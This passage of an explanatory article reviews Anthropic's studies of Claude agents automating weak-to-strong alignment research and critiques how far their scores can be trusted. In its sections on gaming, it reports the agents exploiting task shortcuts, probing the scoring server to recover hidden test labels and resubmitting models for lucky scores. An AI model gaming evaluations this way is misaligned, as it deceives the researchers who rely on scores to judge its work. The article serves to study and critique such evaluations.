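- eliciting answers without labels;
- using reinforcement learning to train the student to write critiques that help the supervisor.

Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over the work. Each had an isolated workspace, the code for the earlier methods and access to a forum where the agents shared findings. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, but an agent could send its predictions to a server and receive a PGR score any number of times. After five days and about 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

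The comparison with the human score somewhat favors the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to build on. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The human score of 0.23 is therefore a poor estimate of what people could achieve with the same effort. This doesn't make the agents less useful, because agent-hours are cheap.

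People also helped by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives interpretability tools and reweighting the data as examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, well short of 0.97. Agents did worse with more detailed guidance, such as a fixed workflow or a pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. When they could choose their own workflow, they ran small experiments to test an idea before committing to full training.

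### What the agents found

Wen and colleagues describe five of the methods in detail. The one that scored 0.97 is not among them.

| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Find a consistent signal in the student's activations, then make the student's answers more confident and consistent |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimate how reliable each weak label is and correct it with the student's own opinion |
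| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keep the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's internal representations |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels of examples that the student has trouble learning |

The highest-scoring of the five has these steps:

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders. Train a probe on its activations to find a direction that favours the same reply whichever comes first. This is the consistency search (CCS), and it uses no labels, so the probe can't tell which end of the direction means "better". Choose the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
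2. Resample the training examples so that those on which the probe and the weak label agree appear more often. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong, so those examples rarely appear.
3. Fine-tune the student on the resampled examples for one pass.
4. Try small random changes to a set of adjustable weights, and move the weights towards changes that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent. Measure this on 200 unlabelled training examples.
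5. Do all of this with 16 random seeds and combine the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

In step 4, the score for one pair of replies is

$$\big(1 - |p_1 - (1 - p_2)|\big) \times |2p_1 - 1|$$

where $p_1$ is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and $p_2$ is the same probability after the replies swap places. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.15 scores 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. One that simply prefers whichever reply comes first, giving 0.9 both times, scores only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

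The supervisor does little in this method except indicate which answer people want, which fits the earlier evidence that a capable student needs little help on familiar tasks. Step 4 looks risky, though, because Rahman and colleagues found that rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse. The swap prevents one simple failure, but the student could still become confident about another consistent feature, such as the length of a reply. The agents could discard versions in which this happened by using the PGR score, which a developer can't calculate without correct labels.

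Averaging 16 students may also have inflated the score. If the ceiling was the accuracy of a single model trained on correct labels, part of the recovered gap comes from the averaging, which would probably have raised the ceiling too.

The EM posterior method treats each weak label as uncertain evidence. It prompts the untrained student to pick the better reply, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how reliable each weak label is from features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's answer matches the label. Finally, it combines the label with the student's answers using Bayes' rule.

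Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the weak label favours B. If labels like this one are right 60% of the time, the probability of A is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

so the corrected label favours A. If such labels are right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.21 and the supervisor's choice stands. The student trains on these probabilities, and its new predictions help to re-estimate how reliable the labels are. The program does this twice.

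The MDL curriculum is simple. It trains for two passes on the half of the labels about which the supervisor is most confident, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. It reached 0.68, while none of the human baselines exceeded 0.23, even though one of them already trained on confident labels. Small details of training may matter more than earlier researchers realized, or repeated scoring may have inflated the result. Wen and colleagues found that the complexity of the agents' methods rose at first and then levelled off while PGR continued to rise, so the later gains probably did not come from added complexity.

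### How the agents gamed the score

On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer. On the programming task, agents worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were usually right. They also ran the programs against their own tests.

Others exploited the scoring server. An agent could change its prediction for only one test example and see whether the PGR rose. Agents did this to find the correct labels for the five examples they were least certain about. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process.

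Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that used hacks such as the mathematics and programming shortcuts. But none of the researchers had predicted the hacks, and agents found new ones after each patch. Capping the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The second test sets didn't reliably expose the shortcuts either, since some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also did well on those sets.

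The researchers ran the search on the chat preference dataset because it was harder to game. They held out mathematics and programming to test whether the methods transferred.

### Correct labels by way of the score

The correct labels still had an influence after they were deleted from the agents' workspaces, because the server used them to calculate every PGR. The labels can raise a score in at least three ways, and only the first is obvious cheating.

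An agent can recover the test labels by changing one answer at a time and resubmitting. With 1,000 test questions, a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 80%, each change moves the PGR by 0.005. If the score rises, the new answer is correct. A thousand submissions would reveal every label.

Selecting the best-scoring version can also raise the score by luck. Suppose 100 versions of a student each have a true accuracy of 70%, for a PGR of 0.5. On 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a measured accuracy by about 1.4 points. If the versions' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 100 would score about 3.6 points too high, and the reported PGR would be 0.68, although no version was better than any other. Versions trained on the same labels share many mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller.

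In the third way, which involves no luck, an agent uses the score to choose the kind of method that suits the task. Some methods rely on the student's own predictions and others rely more on the supervisor, and either kind may work better on a given task. The chosen method may really be better, and it may use no correct labels when it runs, but finding out that it was right for this task required them.

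Wen and colleagues acknowledge that, because scoring was unlimited, their test set was essentially a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The PGR of 0.97 therefore measures how well the search did on the data it was optimizing for.

An optimist can reply that developers have correct labels for many tasks. They could use those tasks to search for a method, then apply it unchanged where no labels exist. The plan is reasonable if methods transfer, so the transfer tests matter more than the headline score.

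### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and programming, adjusting the training settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still double the human baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. It relied heavily on the untrained student's answers, which were much less accurate on programming problems.

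The mathematics results are good evidence that the agents found more than quirks of one chat dataset, though adjusting the settings by score would again require correct labels. The programming results show a risk in the optimist's plan, because a developer with a new task and no labels would not know whether the second method would recover most of the gap or do harm.

The trial on a production model was less successful. The researchers used one of the methods and Anthropic's own training systems to train Claude Sonnet 4 on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

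Anthropic's two accounts differ about which method this trial tested. The announcement says it was the agents' most effective method, while the technical post identifies it as EM posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. The technical post is more specific and probably right. If so, the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) follows the announcement and reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production". That describes the trial fairly but is probably too strong for the best method.

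Wen and colleagues think the trial failed because the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. If the student gives both replies a 50% chance and the weak label is right 60% of the time, the Bayes calculation gives the supervisor's choice a corrected probability of 60%. No label changes, so the method differs little from ordinary training on weak labels.

The researchers had asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B. They suspect that letting it reason first might produce clearer preferences, so they attribute the failure to elicitation rather than a fundamental limit. This explanation is plausible, but it also means the method works best when the strong model readily states a good opinion before training, which is the easy case for weak supervision.

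### A follow-up with hidden tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) addressed several of these problems. Wen and Kirchner had also worked on the April study. The new agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The score was the share of the distance between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that a method closed.

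This time, agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve on any one benchmark scored zero overall. Another AI model checked each method's code before it ran. The researchers kept one benchmark hidden for each kind of behaviour, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

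In a separate test, optimizing for only one benchmark did not produce a result that generalized. This may help explain the uneven transfer of the April search, which used a single chat dataset. Wen and colleagues had recommended using several datasets in future searches.

Cheating was less common, but Chen and colleagues still confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The researchers also warn that an agent team's best result is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

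People's ideas mattered less than in April. The researchers collected proposals from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research, who each had up to eight hours. The agents surpassed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, though the people could not test and revise their ideas. Agents did no better when they started from a human proposal, even when five agents were given different ones. This seems to conflict with the April finding about starting points, possibly because these proposals were specific, whereas the April directions were vague and left the agents free to choose their own methods.

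In another test on a production model, Chen and colleagues searched for a method directly on that model instead of transferring one from small models. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, which needed only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

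This production result is more encouraging than the one in April, but the study tested something different. The agent optimized for the same kind of audit that supplied the final score, and the study did not use PGR or a weak supervisor's labels. The result supports the claim that agents can do useful alignment research when someone has built a good test, but it doesn't show that weak supervision works better than the April study suggested.

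### Missing effort or an optimized benchmark

The optimistic reading is that much of the gap remained because people had not tried enough methods. The results on chat and mathematics support this, at least for one pair of models. They also make EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training already elicits nearly everything look premature. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

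Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also takes a hopeful view. In his newsletter, *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) calls the study a very early sign that AI research itself could be automated, while noting the failed trial on Sonnet 4. He thinks the main question is when agents will be able to choose research directions, which he sees as the only meaningful role people played in the study. But people also chose the problem and the score, built the datasets and disqualified the entries that gamed them.

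Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute emphasize this remaining human work in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They cite the April study as an example of agents optimizing a measure that people designed. At this stage, people must still judge whether the agents improved the property that matters or only its measure, and whether a result will hold outside the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise when they have no clear standard of success and human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

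They expect these judgements to become harder as agents do more of the research. If developers train agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may eventually design the measures as well, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the work that relies on it. Both problems could arise even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

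Anthropic thinks weak-to-strong research could help with this problem. If agents found methods that worked across many areas, developers could use those methods to train better automated researchers for tasks with no clear score, such as deciding which projects are worth doing. The original plan to automate alignment research relied on something similar. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task if they can't evaluate performance on it.

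They suggest testing on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on completed research that is too recent for the agents to have seen. For weak-to-strong methods, the first suggestion could mean letting non-experts supervise the student and using the experts' answers only once, after the method is final. The April study came closest to this with its mathematics and programming tasks. One of its two methods helped on both tasks, and the other helped on only one.

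The pessimistic reading is therefore right that the score of 0.97 mostly measures successful optimization, and that the one attempt to use an April method in production gave no clear benefit. Treating the whole result as gaming goes too far, because a method chosen on chat data would have been unlikely to recover 94% of the gap on mathematics by luck. The evidence supports the optimistic reading better for research with a reliable score than for supervising models whose answers nobody can check.
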